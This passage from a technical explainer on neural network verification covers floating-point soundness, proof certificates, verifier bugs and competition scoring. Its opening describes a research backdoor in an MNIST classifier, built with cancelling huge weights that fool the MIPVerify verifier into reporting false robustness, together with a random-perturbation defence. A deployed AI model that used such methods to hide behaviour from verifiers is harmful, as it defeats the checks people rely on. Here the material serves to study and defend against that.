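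Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 gets a different class from x = 0.75. They tried 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, with 500 variants of the network for each. Such inputs exist, but MIPVerify found none in any of the 8,500 networks, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

Such a large weight is easy to spot, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2^54, typical weights are then only about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. These networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers whenever ω was above 2^54, and in more than 92% of cases at 2^54.

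They then used the construction to hide a backdoor in the digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed an exact robust error of 4.38%. If the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the altered network shifts its answer to the next digit. This pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the permitted change of 0.1 is enough to trigger the backdoor in any of them. The true robust error is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still returned 4.38%.

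Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel. In about half of cases this permanently disables the backdoor, and in the other half the verifier can detect it. In one test with the backdoor still working, MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3% of the images. The changes did not affect test accuracy. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would evade this defence.

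### Repairs and their cost

Outward rounding makes a verifier's bounds safe by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With four digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334. According to Jia and Rinard, some incomplete verifiers, including DeepPoly, already did this and also allowed for rounding in the network. But this allowance holds only for certain implementations. Switching to the Winograd method or a number format with fewer digits can invalidate the result, so Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers specify which implementations a proof covers.

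Few developers say their tools are sound for floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers said so in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers limit the claim to calculations on the CPU, although PyRAT competed on a machine with a GPU. The description of α,β-CROWN mentions 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but no such guarantee.

A verifier that uses an LP solver can discard the solver's reported minimum and keep only its multipliers. Any multipliers give a valid bound if the verifier accounts for every term that fails to cancel. In the small network, with the same multiplier λ for both upper lines, the objective was

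2.5 − 2λ − (1 − λ)·(a1 + a2) − λ·x1.

Suppose the solver returns λ = 0.999999 and treats 1 − λ as 0. The safe calculation keeps this term and evaluates it at its worst case, a1 = a2 = 2. The bound becomes −0.500001 instead of −0.5. With outward rounding, this proves the bound regardless of the solver's tolerances. The calculation takes little extra computation, but the bound becomes useless if the variables have very wide ranges. Backward substitution gives a bound of this kind directly, so only the rounding in its sums has to be accounted for.

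A verifier that uses exact arithmetic with fractions makes no rounding errors. Jia and Rinard doubted that this would be fast enough for the many calculations in a network. The neuron bounds would also have to be computed exactly, and the proof would still apply only to a network that runs without rounding errors.

One can also quantise the network so that rounding errors can be corrected. If all activations are multiples of 1/16, all weights are multiples of 1/64 and all biases are multiples of 1/1024, then every weighted sum is a multiple of 1/1024. As long as an implementation's error stays below 1/2048, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so every such implementation agrees with the verifier. However, there is much less research on training and verifying these quantised networks.

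### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Take the case of the small network that Planet's LP ruled out, with the first neuron on and the second off. A counterexample there would have to satisfy

a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1.

Adding these up gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The multipliers that produce such a contradiction, here all equal to 1, form a Farkas certificate. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, though finding them may take a sophisticated solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes checking them with exact fractions, so that the check doesn't rely on the solver's tolerances. It proves that the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

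A complete proof needs a certificate for every closed case, a check that the cases cover the whole region, and a justification for every neuron bound it uses. Such proofs become large, partly because verifiers store many intermediate results that the proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that remove them. On average, the best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark.

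Some verifiers first replace the network with a smaller, abstract one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that existing proof-producing verifiers did not support this step. They divide the proof into two parts, one showing that the property holds for the abstract network and one showing that the result carries over to the original. They describe their work as preliminary.

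A checker can have bugs too, which is a reason to build it in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean. It runs and verifies the network from the same definition, so exporting to another format cannot introduce errors. TorchLean computes interval bounds itself. For tighter bounds, an outside solver supplies a certificate, and Lean recalculates each step and accepts the certificate only if the results match.

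The annual competition does not yet require proofs. Ladner and colleagues call it a longer-term goal for tools to supply a proof with every "unsat" verdict.

### Ordinary bugs

Software bugs also cause wrong verdicts. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on their networks with planted counterexamples, and three of the verifiers declared some of these networks robust. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks, which use average pooling. Both computed bounds with a library written as if pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. When they split on neurons, both tools wrongly reported that one network was robust at all nine inputs with a planted counterexample. Because they shared this code, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

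The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which wrongly verified 90% of the planted cases on one small vision transformer and 100% on another. In that year's competition, it had reported every property in a vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool had found a counterexample. The organisers later found that its results were unsound. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

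A simple test can catch some bugs of this kind. ACT, one of the 2026 entries, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds ACT computed. A value clearly outside its bounds reveals an error.

### Checking a counterexample

Checking a reported counterexample means confirming that the input lies in the permitted region, running the network on it, and testing whether the output violates the property. If two competition tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers ignore any output values it submits and compute their own with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

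Borderline cases need a rule for rounding. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on all constraints, which changes the problem being solved. For example, the small network's property is true on the box of radius 1.2499, where y is at least 0.0002. But y is 0 at x1 = 1.25 and x2 = 0, so a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would make that point count as a counterexample, and both "proved" and "refuted" could count as correct.

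Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds.

A wrong answer costs as many points as 15 correct ones earn. In the main track of 2026, the organisers counted these wrong answers, including violations reported without a valid counterexample:

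| Tool | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so most of the tool's errors may not be false proofs. The organisers detected no errors from the other five tools, which include Vibecheck and PyRAT.

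### Judging a claimed verification

- Network file: Is the verified file the one in use? Converting it, merging layers or reducing its precision can change the outputs.
- Input region: How large is ε, and in what units? A change of 8 grey levels out of 255 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Property: Does the proof cover every wrong class or only one? Must the correct class come first, or only stay among the top two?
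- Arithmetic: Does the proof allow for rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network? Is it a proof at all? NNV, for instance, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
- Undecided cases: How many are there, and did an attack find counterexamples for any of them?
- Timeouts: Do they count as failures? For the wide CIFAR-10 network in Konstantin Kaulen's tests, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of the images and timed out on 14.3%. Leaving the timeouts out of the total would raise the certified share to 70.4%.
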